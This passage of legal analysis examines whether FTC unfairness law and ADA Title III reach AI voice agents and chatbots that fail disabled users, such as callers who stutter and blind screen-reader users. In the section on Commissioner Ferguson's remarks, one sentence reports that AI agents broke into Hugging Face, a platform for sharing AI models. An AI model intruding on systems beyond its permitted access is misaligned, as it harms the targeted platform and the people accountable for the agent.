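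Suppose a pharmacy chain replaces the staff who answer its phones with an AI voice agent. A man who stutters calls to refill his blood pressure medicine. The agent starts speaking while he is still on the first sound of the drug's name, reads back the wrong drug, and hangs up after three attempts. The line offers no way to reach a person. This could easily happen with current technology, given the error rates that Toyin and colleagues found on stuttered speech and the interruptions recorded in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*.

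In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that substantial injury usually means financial loss or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional harm does not ordinarily count. Going without blood pressure medicine is a health risk, so the FTC could probably prove substantial injury if it found customers who had missed doses. If the same voice agent took bookings for a bowling alley, the caller would lose a few minutes and perhaps feel humiliated, and the FTC would struggle to show substantial injury. Whether an injury is substantial may therefore depend more on what people use the phone line for than on how badly the software performs.

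The FTC can also add up small injuries. In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2022), UCLA law professor Andrew Selbst and Microsoft researcher Solon Barocas argue that when AI works worse for some groups, a small injury becomes substantial if large parts of the population suffer it. This argument helps less with a rare disability. About 1% of adults stutter, so a medium-sized company might turn away only a few hundred customers for this reason. The FTC would do better to count everyone the agent fails, including people with dysarthria and people whose accents it transcribes badly. It can do so because Section 5 protects consumers in general.

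The pharmacy chain's best defense is probably that the caller could have avoided the injury. Courts look at whether consumers had "a free and informed choice", as the Ninth Circuit put it in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). The chain would point out that the caller could have used its website, gone to the counter or moved to another pharmacy. Many people who stutter can use a website without difficulty, but someone who is blind and also has a speech disability might be unable to use either the phone line or the website. The caller may also be unable to change pharmacies if his health plan pays only for this one.

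Selbst and Barocas reply that consumers lack the information to choose. Most AI developers do not test their systems for bias, let alone publish the results, and consumers have even less choice when the AI belongs to a company they have to deal with. This is a good answer for the man's first call, when he could not have known that the line would fail him, but it is weaker for the second call, when he does. The FTC could still argue that he has to make a special trip for every refill, but the injury would then be the cost of the trip.

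In a case against a chat app, it is even harder to show that users could not reasonably have avoided the injury. A blind user whose app does not read out its replies can often switch to one that does, although switching is harder for a subscriber who has already paid for a year.

### The cost of a human fallback

Only benefits to consumers or competition count against the injury. The pharmacy's savings on wages therefore matter only if they reach customers, for example through lower prices. An agent that answers immediately at three in the morning benefits most callers. If a court weighed the benefits of the whole phone system against the harm to one caller in a hundred, the company would probably win.

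The FTC would therefore try to define the practice more narrowly, as running the agent with no way to reach a person. The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024), a summary of an article by Selbst and Barocas, describes a similar argument that a product's overall benefits do not excuse the harm done by one of its features. Most callers benefit from the lack of a human option only through what it saves the company.

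Suppose, for illustration, that the chain receives 100,000 calls a month, and each call costs $5 with a person and $0.50 with the agent. Automating every call would save $450,000 a month. If only the 1% of callers who stutter reached a person, the chain would lose $4,500 of that saving. If 30% of all callers chose a person because they preferred one, it would lose $135,000. It would also have to keep staff on duty when few people were calling.

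Most of the cost would come from callers who could have used the agent. The company could limit it by transferring a call only after the agent had failed twice to understand, or by letting customers type their prescription number on the keypad. Better software might also help, since Moure and colleagues reduced errors by training a model on other kinds of impaired speech. A pharmacy or health insurer that ignored such cheap fixes would be a much better target for the FTC than a restaurant with the same phone system.

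### The Passport and Rite Aid cases

The FTC appears never to have brought an unfairness case because disabled people could not use a product. Its case against accessiBe rested on deception. *Lessons from the Pandemic* (Grant, 2021) included the FTC among the agencies that were unlikely to solve the problem of web inaccessibility unless Congress passed new legislation. The two closest precedents concern race and sex, not disability. Both ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning.

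The first was against Passport Automotive Group, a car dealer in the Washington, D.C., area. In October 2022, the FTC alleged that Passport added bogus fees to its prices and charged Black and Latino buyers more for credit than similar white buyers. Passport also charged Black customers at least one extra fee 24% more often and Latino customers 42% more often, according to Mondaq's *FTC Announces Landmark Unfair Discrimination Case Against Auto Dealer*.

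The complaint had four counts. Two alleged deception, one about vehicle prices and the other about whether buyers had to pay certain fees. Another relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The remaining count, headed "Unfair Discrimination", alleged that charging Black and Latino buyers more was itself unfair under Section 5. The FTC had never explicitly made that claim before. It may have needed this count because, as Mondaq noted, it did not specifically allege that the extra fees were part of the credit, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act might not have covered them.

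The Democratic majority explained its vote in a joint statement, *In the Matter of Passport Auto Group* (Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, 2022). The majority argued that the buyers suffered substantial injury because they paid more for the same products and services. The buyers could not avoid this injury because they typically had no way of knowing what white customers paid, and the pricing had no benefits to offset the harm. The case against the pharmacy would be harder to make on every point, because the caller pays nothing extra and knows at once that the line has failed, and the agent does help other customers. A footnote adds that discrimination can also cause substantial non-financial injury, but the majority did not need that argument to reach its decision.

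Passport and two of its executives agreed to pay more than $3.3 million, which the FTC sent to customers.

The Rite Aid case is closer to the voice agent because it involved AI that a company bought and never tested. The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. When the system matched a customer with a photo in its database, it alerted employees on their phones. Employees then followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

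The system produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, a single photo set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Another alert matched a Black woman with a photo that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked her to leave before they realized the mistake. The FTC alleged that false matches were especially likely for women and for Black, Asian and Latino customers.

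Rite Aid did not test the technology's accuracy before using it or get test results from either of its two vendors. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any promise of accuracy. Employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of the alerts, so Rite Aid could not tell how often the system was wrong. The FTC sued only Rite Aid and treated the lack of testing as the company's own failure. This reasoning also fits the voice agent, because a pharmacy that never asks how its agent performs for people who stutter, and does not track why callers hang up, makes much the same mistake.

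The complaint had two counts, both for unfairness:

- **Facial recognition:** Rite Aid used the technology without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm from false matches.
- **Data security:** Rite Aid failed to maintain the security program that a 2010 FTC order required.

The FTC's list of injuries in the facial recognition count included employees keeping customers from buying medicines and other things they needed. That is the closest the agency has come to treating lost access as a substantial injury. The FTC also listed searches, public accusations and calls to the police, and it might not have sued over lost purchases alone.

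Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, and the FTC asked for an injunction but no refunds. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years and required it to delete the customer photos and any algorithms it had built from them.

The order covers disability even though the complaint did not. Before Rite Aid could use any other biometric system for security, it had to test whether error rates differed by disability, race, sex or age. It also had to assess whether customers could avoid the system without losing access to its stores or online services. Under the order, biometric information includes voices, and security includes controlling access to information. If Rite Aid had checked callers' identity by voice, it would have had to find out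 whether the check locked out people who stutter. It would not have had to test a voice agent that only took refill requests. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the order will probably not lead to any test results.

### What unfairness adds to discrimination law

Selbst and Barocas give an example similar to the phone line, in which voice recognition in consumer electronics works worse for some groups. Buyers in those groups do not get what they paid for, lose time dealing with errors and probably suffer a loss of dignity. Selbst and Barocas argue that no discrimination statute addresses the problem, because these statutes apply to particular areas such as employment, credit and housing.

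The gap is narrower for disability than that example suggests, because the ADA covers many private businesses and probably applies to the pharmacy. An unfairness claim would add more against the company that built the voice agent, which discrimination statutes reach less easily.

The FTC also has advantages over a disabled person who sues alone. A private plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury of their own, but the FTC can act on likely injury to many people. An arbitration clause in a customer's contract does not bind the FTC. The agency can also demand the company's call records before it sues, which helps when an update may have removed the barrier before anyone investigates.

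*Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, by Selbst and Barocas, proposes that the FTC treat discriminatory AI the way it has treated data security. For two decades, the agency published guidance and settled cases against companies with the worst practices, and other companies learned from the settlements what the FTC expected. An accessibility program on this model might begin with providers of essential services that have done no accessibility testing and offer no human alternative.

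Data security cases also show how such a program could fail. According to the 2022 paper, courts had upheld the approach when they reviewed it. The Third Circuit did so in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about a hotel company. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order that required a "reasonable" security program without specifying what the company had to do. An order to make a voice agent "accessible" could fail for the same reason. No standard comparable to WCAG appears to define how well a voice agent must handle stuttered speech, so the FTC would have to order something specific, such as transferring callers to a person after two failed attempts.

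Selbst and Barocas are least convincing on the weighing of benefits. They call cost-benefit analysis incoherent for problems of discrimination and argue that benefits to the majority cannot excuse discrimination against a minority. Many people would agree with that moral principle, but Congress required the weighing, and a judge is unlikely to skip it. The narrower argument about the missing human option is safer because it fits the test Congress wrote.

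The two also want harm to a group's social standing to count as substantial injury, according to The Regulatory Review. This would cover the bowling alley, where the caller's main injury is humiliation, but it is hard to reconcile with the FTC's 1980 policy on emotional harm.

### Congress and the Texas ruling

The main legal objection is that Congress has already decided how the law should deal with discrimination. Commissioner Noah Phillips, a Republican, raised it in the Passport case. Auto Remarketing's *Dissent over FTC action against dealer group questions 'unfairness jurisdiction'* reported that he accepted three of the four counts but dissented from the unfairness count. Phillips argued that Congress had written specific statutes on discrimination and that the FTC was departing from the policy they set. The same objection would apply to disability. Congress chose which private businesses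 the ADA covers, so a company it doesn't cover could argue that the FTC was imposing a duty Congress had decided against.

Khan and colleagues replied that a practice that meets the three conditions violates Section 5 even if it is also discriminatory. They relied on *Wyndham*, in which the hotel company argued unsuccessfully that Congress had dealt with cybersecurity in other statutes. They also pointed out that Congress knew about the discrimination statutes when it later enacted the unfairness test. This argument about timing works for disability too, because the ADA dates from 1990 and the test from 1994.

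In 2023, a federal court in Texas took a view closer to Phillips's in *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises banks and lenders, has its own power over unfair practices, under a test very similar to the FTC's. In March 2022, it told its examiners to treat discrimination as unfair even where the credit statute did not apply, such as when a bank refused someone a checking account (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Texas Federal District Court Invalidates CFPB Exam Manual Changes*, 2023). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and six other business groups sued.

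On September 8, 2023, the court ruled that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. The court relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency that claims a power of great importance to have clear permission from Congress (Houghton, 2024, *Chamber of Commerce v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*). It struck down the new instructions entirely and, according to Manatt's *CFPB Loses Major UDAAP Case*, barred the CFPB from acting on that interpretation against members of the seven plaintiff groups.

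The CFPB appealed the ruling to the Fifth Circuit in November 2023. The Chamber was still defending it in October 2024, when its lawyers filed their *Appellees' Brief* (Dickey and Von Bokern, 2024). No appeals court appears to have overturned the ruling.

The law firm Kelley Drye's *Texas Court Puts Hold on CFPB's Use of Unfairness Authority* warns that the decision could also limit the FTC, and notes that both agencies had used unfairness against practices they saw as discriminatory. The ruling does not bind the FTC, and other courts can disagree with it. Still, a company facing an unfairness case would cite it, especially in Texas.

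The FTC could reduce this risk by alleging consumer injury instead of discrimination. It alleged discrimination by name in Passport. In its Rite Aid complaint, filed three months after the Texas ruling, it alleged that the company had injured customers with untested technology, and it used the unequal error rates as evidence. A similar complaint about a voice agent would cite the medicines customers missed and the company's failure to test the agent. The FTC would not have to claim the kind of general power over discrimination that the Texas court rejected.

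This form would also suit the current administration better. Babwah Brennen and colleagues describe a 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The order does not change any statute, but a case that relied only on worse results for disabled callers would closely resemble a disparate-impact claim.

The Texas ruling against the CFPB affects banks more directly. Section 5 exempts banks, federal credit unions and airlines from the FTC's authority. If a bank's voice agent could not understand a customer who stutters, the CFPB or the banking regulators would handle any unfairness claim.

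### Ferguson's view of unfairness

In his 2024 dissent in the Rytr case, then-Commissioner Ferguson took a narrow view of unfairness, arguing that the FTC must prove substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid. According to Zweifel-Keegan's summary in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he also argued that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool exceeded the FTC's power and would discourage innovation. When the FTC later set the order aside, it concluded that the original case had not met the requirements of Section 5.

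The Rytr reasoning would help the developer of the voice agent more than the pharmacy. The developer could say that it sold a general tool and that the pharmacy chose to remove the human option. The pharmacy, however, chose the phone system, and its own customers were injured. Ferguson's demand for proof would still make the FTC's work harder, because a benchmark showing high error rates would probably not satisfy him. Investigators would need to find customers who had gone without their medicine.

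Ferguson's more recent remarks are somewhat more encouraging for disabled consumers. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he argued that companies are responsible for what their AI agents do. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He was speaking after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A few days later, news reports said that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR.

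Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". A voice agent can leave a detailed trail, including recordings, transcripts and the time each caller hung up. Under his principle, the pharmacy could not escape responsibility by blaming the agent. But he was talking about agents that cause harm by acting, and the principle would have to be extended considerably to cover an agent that fails to serve someone. He also said it was too early for new laws and that the FTC should enforce the ones it has. That position allows for an accessibility case but does not suggest that he plans to bring one.

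### What the FTC can win and who can sue

A company usually pays no civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5. The FTC can seek penalties in three situations:

- The company breaks an FTC order that already applies to it.
- It breaks an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, and it knew or should have known that the rule prohibited its conduct.
- It does something that it actually knows is unlawful, after the FTC has condemned the practice in a final order against any company.

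None of the three situations applies here, since the pharmacy is not under an order, the FTC has no rule on accessibility, and the agency has not condemned inaccessible products as unfair. Consent orders do not count in the third situation, so even if the FTC settled with one pharmacy chain, the next chain to make the same mistake would face no penalty.

Refunds are not much easier to obtain. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital*, the FTC has relied mainly on Section 19 of the FTC Act, which allows refunds when a company has broken a rule. Otherwise the FTC must first win an administrative order, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Carelessly buying a bad voice agent would hardly meet that standard.

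In the Passport case, the FTC could also use the credit statute, which it can enforce like one of its own rules. It has no such power under the ADA. A refund would not help the caller much anyway, because the call was free and his loss was access to his medicine.

The FTC could realistically hope for an order requiring the pharmacy to add a human option and test the agent with disabled callers. Every customer would benefit, and the company would face penalties if it broke the order. But to sue in federal court for an injunction, the FTC needs reason to believe that the company is breaking the law or is about to. The FTC therefore stressed in its Rite Aid complaint that the company had stopped using facial recognition only after learning that press coverage was imminent, and that it could easily start again. A pharmacy that brought back its phone staff as soon as the FTC contacted it might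 avoid an injunction, but the agency could still bring a case before its own administrative judge.

The man who could not refill his prescription cannot bring a Section 5 case himself, because courts have held since the 1970s that the FTC Act gives consumers no private right of action. He would have to sue the pharmacy under the ADA or a state statute.

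## The Americans with Disabilities Act and private AI services

Title III of the ADA bans disability discrimination by private businesses open to the public. The man whose pharmacy put an AI voice agent on its phones can sue the pharmacy under Title III without waiting for the FTC to act or proving a substantial injury. A customer whom a bowling alley's phone agent cannot understand because of a disability has the same claim.

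### What the customer must prove

The customer first has to show that he has a disability, which is usually easy. The DOJ regulations in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability by Public Accommodations* treat a condition as a disability if it substantially limits a major life activity, such as speaking, seeing or hearing. Courts are supposed to read that definition broadly.

The plaintiff must also show that the business owns, leases or operates a "place of public accommodation". The regulations define this as a facility that falls into at least one of twelve categories, such as places of lodging, sales establishments and service establishments. They specifically name pharmacies, bowling alleys, clothing stores, banks, lawyers' offices and travel services.

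The last element is a denial of "full and equal enjoyment" of what the business offers. Under the statute (govinfo, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*), a business discriminates if it shuts out a disabled customer, gives him a worse service, or gives him a separate service that is less effective. Running the business in a way that has a discriminatory effect also counts, so the customer does not have to prove that anyone at the pharmacy meant to exclude him.

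In technology cases, plaintiffs mostly rely on the duty of effective communication, which requires a business to provide "auxiliary aids and services" when a disabled customer needs them to communicate. eCFR's *Subpart C—Specific Requirements* lists interpreters, captions, screen reader software and "accessible electronic and information technology" among these aids. The business chooses the aid, but the aid must work, arrive in time, and protect the customer's privacy and independence. The business may not require customers to bring someone to interpret, so a pharmacy, for example, could not tell a customer to have a relative call instead.

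A business must also make reasonable modifications to its policies and practices when a disabled customer needs them. The pharmacy's policy of never transferring a caller to a person is an obvious candidate for modification. Courts often expect the customer to have asked for the change first, which is difficult when callers can't reach a person.

One rule specifically requires automated phone systems to provide effective real-time communication with people who use auxiliary aids, including text telephones and relay services. The DOJ wrote it before AI voice agents existed, and its wording probably doesn't cover a caller who stutters and uses no aid, although the general duty still protects that caller. The rule would apply if the caller used a speech-to-speech relay service, in which a trained operator repeats the caller's words. An AI agent that hung up during the operator's pauses would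 violate the rule.

### The defenses

A business can refuse a modification if it proves that the change would fundamentally alter what it offers. It can refuse to provide an auxiliary aid on the same ground, or because the aid would be an undue burden, meaning significant difficulty or expense. The regulations require weighing the cost of the aid against the resources of the business and, where relevant, its parent company. A national pharmacy chain therefore has a harder time proving an undue burden than a single shop does.

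Even if its defense succeeds, the business must still provide another aid, if one exists, that gives the customer as much access as possible without the burden. Given the speech recognition error rates that Alsayegh and Masood found for severely dysarthric speech, the pharmacy might prove that it could not buy an agent that understood every caller. It would still have to offer a keypad option or a person, and it could not charge disabled callers extra for either.

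Neither defense is likely to succeed for most barriers in chat windows. Labeling a button or announcing a new reply does not alter the service, and developers already know how to do both.

### Businesses with no physical premises

The main dispute over AI products is about the word "place" in Title III, because an AI company may have no location that customers can visit. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether Title III covers such a business, and the Supreme Court has never resolved the question.

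The disagreement began with insurance cases. In *Carparts Distribution Center v. Automotive Wholesaler's Association* (1994), the plaintiffs challenged a health plan that capped benefits for AIDS-related illness. The First Circuit held that Title III is not limited to physical structures. It noted that the statute lists travel services, whose customers often buy by phone or mail, and thought it irrational to protect only customers who walked into an office.

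Unlike some other courts, the Sixth Circuit in *Parker v. Metropolitan Life* (1997) and the Third Circuit in *Ford v. Schering-Plough* (1998) held that a "public accommodation" must be a physical place. They reasoned that every example in the statute's list is a physical place. Both cases involved employees whose disability plans paid less for mental illness than for physical illness.

The Ninth Circuit also requires a physical place, but Title III can cover a website connected to one. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), a blind man could not order through the company's website and app. The court held that Title III covered both because they connected customers to Domino's restaurants. It also rejected the argument that Domino's could not be liable until the DOJ adopted a technical standard.

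Courts have split over whether Title III covers Netflix, a subscription video service. In 2012, a federal court in Massachusetts, which is bound by *Carparts*, let deaf customers sue Netflix over missing captions on streamed videos, and Netflix settled. In *Cullen v. Netflix* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held in an unpublished decision that Title III did not cover Netflix because its services had no connection to a physical place.

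| Appeals court | Leading case | Does Title III cover an online-only business? |
|---|---|---|
| First (includes Massachusetts) | *Carparts* (1994) | Probably yes |
| Seventh (includes Illinois) | *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha* (1999) | Probably yes |
| Third (includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey) | *Ford* (1998) | No |
| Sixth (includes Ohio and Michigan) | *Parker* (1997) | Probably no |
| Ninth (includes California) | *Robles* (2019) | No |
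| Second (includes New York) | None | Undecided; most trial judges say yes |
| Eighth (includes Minnesota) | None | Undecided; a Minnesota judge said yes in 2025 |
| Eleventh (includes Florida) | None in force | Undecided |

The Eleventh Circuit ruled in 2021 that Title III did not cover the website of Winn-Dixie, a supermarket chain, but later vacated that decision. A 2024 summary from Harvard Law School still lists the Eleventh Circuit as siding with businesses, so other summaries of the circuit split may also be out of date.

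Recent rulings conflict on whether Title III covers businesses that operate only online. In 2024, two federal judges in New York held that it does not cover websites without a physical place. One of them, Judge Gregory Woods, ruled in a blind man's suit against Fresh Clean Threads, which sells clothing only through its website (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*). In early 2025, a federal court in Minnesota let a suit against Lion Brand, a web-only merchant, continue. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reported that the Eighth Circuit had not decided the question. According to Mondaq's *Minnesota District Court Says Web Only Businesses Are Subject to Title III*, the Minnesota court declined to follow Third, Sixth and Ninth Circuit decisions because they concerned the content of insurance policies.

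That distinction works for *Ford* and *Parker*, but less well for two Ninth Circuit decisions. *Robles* applied the court's physical-place rule to a website, and *Cullen* applied it to a streaming service.

The latest ruling is probably the worst for users of AI services. On August 7, 2026, a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed *Grossinger v. GoDaddy.com*, in which a customer without a lawyer sued a company that registers domain names and hosts websites. *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026* (Nakata, 2026) reports that he had dealt with GoDaddy "exclusively through web portals or other electronic means". The court refused to let him amend his complaint because no amendment could fix the lack of a physical place. It also doubted that he had a disability, so the case was weak from the start, but its reasoning about premises would apply equally to a company that sells chatbot subscriptions.

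On the text alone, the businesses have the better argument. The statute refers to a "place", which the DOJ's regulations define as a "facility", such as a building, structure or equipment. The plaintiffs' best argument is about the law's purpose. Congress wrote the list of covered businesses in 1990, when a bank or clothing store needed a physical location, and exempting a store once it closes its last branch makes little sense in a law about access to commerce. Judges who give the most weight to a statute's words will probably keep ruling for businesses unless Congress changes the definition.

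### A chatbot on a shop's website

Suppose a blind woman asks about a return in the chat window on a clothing retailer's website, and her screen reader does not read out the answer. If the retailer has stores, she has a good claim almost anywhere, because the chatbot helps customers use the stores' services. If the retailer sells only online, her claim depends on where she sues.

The chain would most naturally reply that she could have called. A business may choose how it communicates, so an accessible alternative can be enough if it is equally effective. Domino's relied on its phone line after the Ninth Circuit sent *Robles* back to the trial court, but the judge rejected that argument in 2021 because Robles had waited on hold for more than 45 minutes at least twice. A phone line that closes at five would be hard to defend as equally effective if the chatbot answers at midnight. The chain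 would have a stronger defense if she could arrange the same return on an ordinary web page that works with her screen reader.

She also has to show that she is likely to return to the website, because a private plaintiff can only ask a court to order changes to future conduct. Courts in New York apply this requirement strictly. In *Fernandez v. Buffalo Billfold* (August 2026), a blind man sued a leather-goods company over its website. The judge concluded from his testimony that he was "merely a 'tester'", someone who checks businesses for compliance. The company had never sold the Brazilian leather he said he wanted, so the judge found that he had no reason to return. Nakata objects that a blind shopper cannot find out what a company sells without searching its website.

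The same month, a federal court in Florida applied a much easier test in *Herrera v. Beach Jads*, accepting a blind tester's statement that he intended to visit in the near future. The defendant did not respond, so the court entered a default judgment without hearing opposing arguments. The woman with the return is in a stronger position than either man because she has already bought something.

### When the shop bought the chatbot

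Most shops do not build their own chatbots, but they still have a legal duty under Title III, which bans a business from discriminating "directly, or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements". A shop that licenses an inaccessible chat window is therefore as liable to its customers as a shop that built one.

Title III is much harder to apply to the developer. It covers those who own, lease or operate a place of public accommodation, and a software company that licenses a chat window does not operate the shop. For these arrangements, the statute also protects only the customers of the covered business that enters into them, and the woman is the shop's customer, not the developer's. She could argue that the developer runs a service establishment of its own, but she would then face the dispute over premises and the problem that she never dealt with the company.

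The shop can try to recover its losses from the developer, as Bloomsybox did from its overlay vendor, or negotiate a contract that makes the developer pay for accessibility claims. A small shop may have little bargaining power, but it can still switch vendors or remove the chat window. A court would probably expect it to consider both before accepting the argument that it could not fix the developer's code.

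This arrangement puts only indirect pressure on developers. If 500 shops use the same defective chat window, a customer may have to sue one shop at a time. A shop that settles may drop the product while the other 499 keep it.

### A subscription assistant with no premises

Suppose a blind subscriber pays monthly for an AI assistant whose latest update removed the labels from its buttons. The company has offices but serves the public only online.

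In California, the subscriber would almost certainly lose a Title III claim under *Cullen*, and *Grossinger* suggests the same result in Pennsylvania. The subscriber would have the best chance in Massachusetts or Illinois, while New York is less certain. The company's terms of service may prevent the subscriber from choosing a court by requiring arbitration or a lawsuit in the company's home state, which is California for most of the largest American AI developers.

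Even in a favorable court, the subscriber must show that the assistant falls within one of the twelve categories of public accommodation. The most likely is "service establishment", which covers travel services and the offices of lawyers and accountants, who provide some of the same help that people now get from an assistant. The company would reply that it sells software, which none of the categories mentions. No court appears to have decided the point.

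The other difficulty is that Title III treats access to a product differently from the product itself. The regulations do not require a business to stock accessible goods, so a bookstore does not have to carry braille editions. In *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha* (1999), another case about insurance limits for AIDS, Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit wrote that a business open to the public, including one in "electronic space", cannot exclude disabled people. The insurer still won, because Title III did not regulate the content of its policies.

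*Doe* would help the subscriber challenge the unlabeled buttons, which keep the subscriber from using a service that others can use. It would help the company if the complaint were that the assistant describes photographs badly or refers to "the green button", because the company could call those answers the content of its product. The subscriber would say that describing a picture to someone who cannot see it is communication, and that the communication failed. For a voice assistant that mishears a man who stutters, the distinction between access and content nearly disappears, since understanding speech is both how users get access to the product and what the company sells.

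### Lawsuits over AI products

No Title III suit over an AI chatbot's own interface appears to be on public record. The closest report is *AI Is Accelerating Brands*, an article from Accessibility.com, which publishes accessibility litigation data and a vendor directory. It describes a regional grocery chain that used an AI website builder and faced an ADA suit within weeks because screen reader users could not use the site. The article names neither the chain nor the court, so readers cannot check the account. The suit would have been an ordinary website case, because the chain was responsible for its site no matter who or what wrote the code.

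Leporini and colleagues, among others, found barriers in chatbots, so the lack of suits does not mean that chatbots work well. Lawyers who file many cases probably prefer barriers they can document easily, such as a product photograph without a description. A chatbot's failure shows up only during a conversation and may be gone after the next update.

Lawsuits over ordinary websites, by contrast, are common. Launey and Vu (2026), lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that defends businesses, have published counts of federal website accessibility suits since 2017.

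| Year | Federal website accessibility suits |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 814 |
| 2018 | 2,258 |
| 2019 | 2,256 |
| 2020 | 2,523 |
| 2021 | 2,895 |
| 2022 | 3,255 |
| 2023 | 2,794 |
| 2024 | 2,452 |
| 2025 | 3,117 |

By Seyfarth's count, website cases made up 36% of federal Title III suits in 2025, up from 28% in 2024. Seyfarth searches case descriptions for keywords and removes irrelevant results by hand, so it may miss some cases. Its count excludes state court cases and demand letters that lead to payment without a suit.

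Where plaintiffs file depends partly on the circuit split over whether the ADA covers businesses without physical premises. In 2025, California's federal courts received 4 website suits and New York's received 1,021, a difference that Launey and Vu attribute largely to how courts treat online-only businesses. New York's total has fallen from 2,560 in 2022 as its judges have demanded more proof that plaintiffs plan to return, and many plaintiffs have moved to state courts. Illinois, in the Seventh Circuit, where precedent favors plaintiffs, rose to third place with 585 suits.

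Accessibility.com's *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026) counted 160 new federal suits that month and examined 92 of them in detail. Of those 92, 96% alleged that the website did not work with screen readers, and 97% came from plaintiffs who had sued before. The law firm Gottlieb & Associates filed 34%. Retailers were the most common targets.

Accessibility.com's count of 160 suits for October 2026 is not comparable with Seyfarth's totals and is probably well below the true number. Accessibility.com reported 95 suits for October 2025 and 60 for November, while Seyfarth found 281 and 231. Accessibility.com's percentages are more useful, although a tracker that misses many cases may miss some kinds more than others.

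### Websites that already had an overlay

Installing an accessibility overlay does not keep a business from being sued. Accessibility.com's *October 2025 Monthly Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap* (2025) reported overlays on 42% of the websites sued that month, or about 40 sites. Accessibility.com found them on 40% the following month, or about 24 sites. UsableNet's *The State of ADA App and Web Accessibility Lawsuits in 2024* reported 700 suits in 2023 against sites with an accessibility widget, roughly 15% of about 4,600 federal and state suits.

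The gap between 15% and 40% is too wide to come from growth alone. The two companies count different courts and may define overlays differently. UsableNet sells accessibility services that compete with overlays, so it has a reason to publicize their failures. Neither figure shows that overlays attract lawsuits, because that would require knowing how many similar shops use one and are never sued. Overlays might be more common among defendants simply because small online retailers buy them and are also the usual targets.

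The figures undercut vendors' claim that an overlay prevents lawsuits. A court decides whether the blind customer could use the site, and the owner's subscription to an overlay is not a defense. At most, the subscription might be evidence of good faith, which a judge considers when setting a civil penalty in a case brought by the government.

### The objection that plaintiffs are running a business

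Business groups and their lawyers say much of this litigation is a way to collect settlements. The law firm Barclay Damon identified seven relatively new plaintiffs who together filed more than 170 suits in 2025, and said that such cases mainly affect small businesses. UsableNet found that ten firms brought 84% of the cases filed in 2023. Settling usually costs a small shop less than defending against even a weak claim, and a lawyer who knows this can file nearly identical complaints in bulk.

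A Missouri law in force since August 28, 2026 gives the state's residents and attorney general a new way to fight abusive website suits (Vu, Launey and Ryan, 2026). The state had 86 such suits in 2025.

Defenders of repeat plaintiffs reply that nobody else enforces the law on this scale. The DOJ brings few cases about private websites, and UsableNet's *2025 MidYear Report* (2025) describes a familiar pattern in which private plaintiffs step in when federal enforcement slows. Title III also leads to repeat plaintiffs because it gives private plaintiffs no damages, so few people would sue over one unusable shop, and the cases are left to those willing to sue often. A blind person who shops online meets barriers on many sites, so a long record of suits does not make any one complaint false. Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues note in *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* that most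 home pages have barriers and that most cases settle because the businesses have few defenses.

Both descriptions can be accurate. The better test is whether the lawsuits get websites repaired, and the evidence is discouraging. A quarter of the businesses sued over web accessibility in 2023 had been sued over it before, according to UsableNet. Some may have repaired their sites and then made them inaccessible again in a redesign, but others probably paid and changed little. A private settlement can end a case without anyone checking the website again.

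For AI products, another weakness of the current enforcement model is that it directs lawsuits toward small retailers with standard websites and away from the large developers whose products many of those retailers will use.

### What a win brings

A private plaintiff who wins under Title III gets a court order requiring the business to stop discriminating, for example by providing an auxiliary aid or changing a policy. The court can also make the business pay the plaintiff's legal fees. Compensatory damages are available only under other laws, such as California's civil rights statute, which sets a minimum amount. In the October 2026 sample, 66% of complaints asked for compensatory damages.

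The business can also end the case by fixing the barrier. In *Jones v. Moscot.com* (2026), a federal court in New York dismissed a claim against an eyewear retailer because the retailer had repaired its website and had measures in place to keep it accessible, according to National Law Review's *ADA Website Accessibility Claim Dismissed as Moot Based on Retailer's Remediation Efforts* (2026). Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Buckhannon* (2001), a plaintiff whose lawsuit prompts a voluntary repair usually cannot recover legal fees. The plaintiff's lawyer may therefore get nothing, which makes a quick settlement more attractive than a long case.

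A blind subscriber to an AI assistant would have a good answer to this defense, because a company that stops its conduct voluntarily has to show that the problem is not reasonably likely to return. The subscriber could point to labels that have disappeared and reappeared with updates, and argue that one accessible release is weak evidence of a lasting fix. The company would need continuing measures like Moscot's, such as testing every release with a screen reader.

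Government suits can bring much more than private ones. The attorney general may sue over a pattern of discrimination or an issue of general public importance, and the court can then award damages to the victims, though not punitive damages, and impose a civil penalty. The statute sets the maximum penalty at $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, but inflation adjustments have since more than doubled those amounts. All the violations in one suit count as a single violation, so for a large company the damages matter far more than the penalty.

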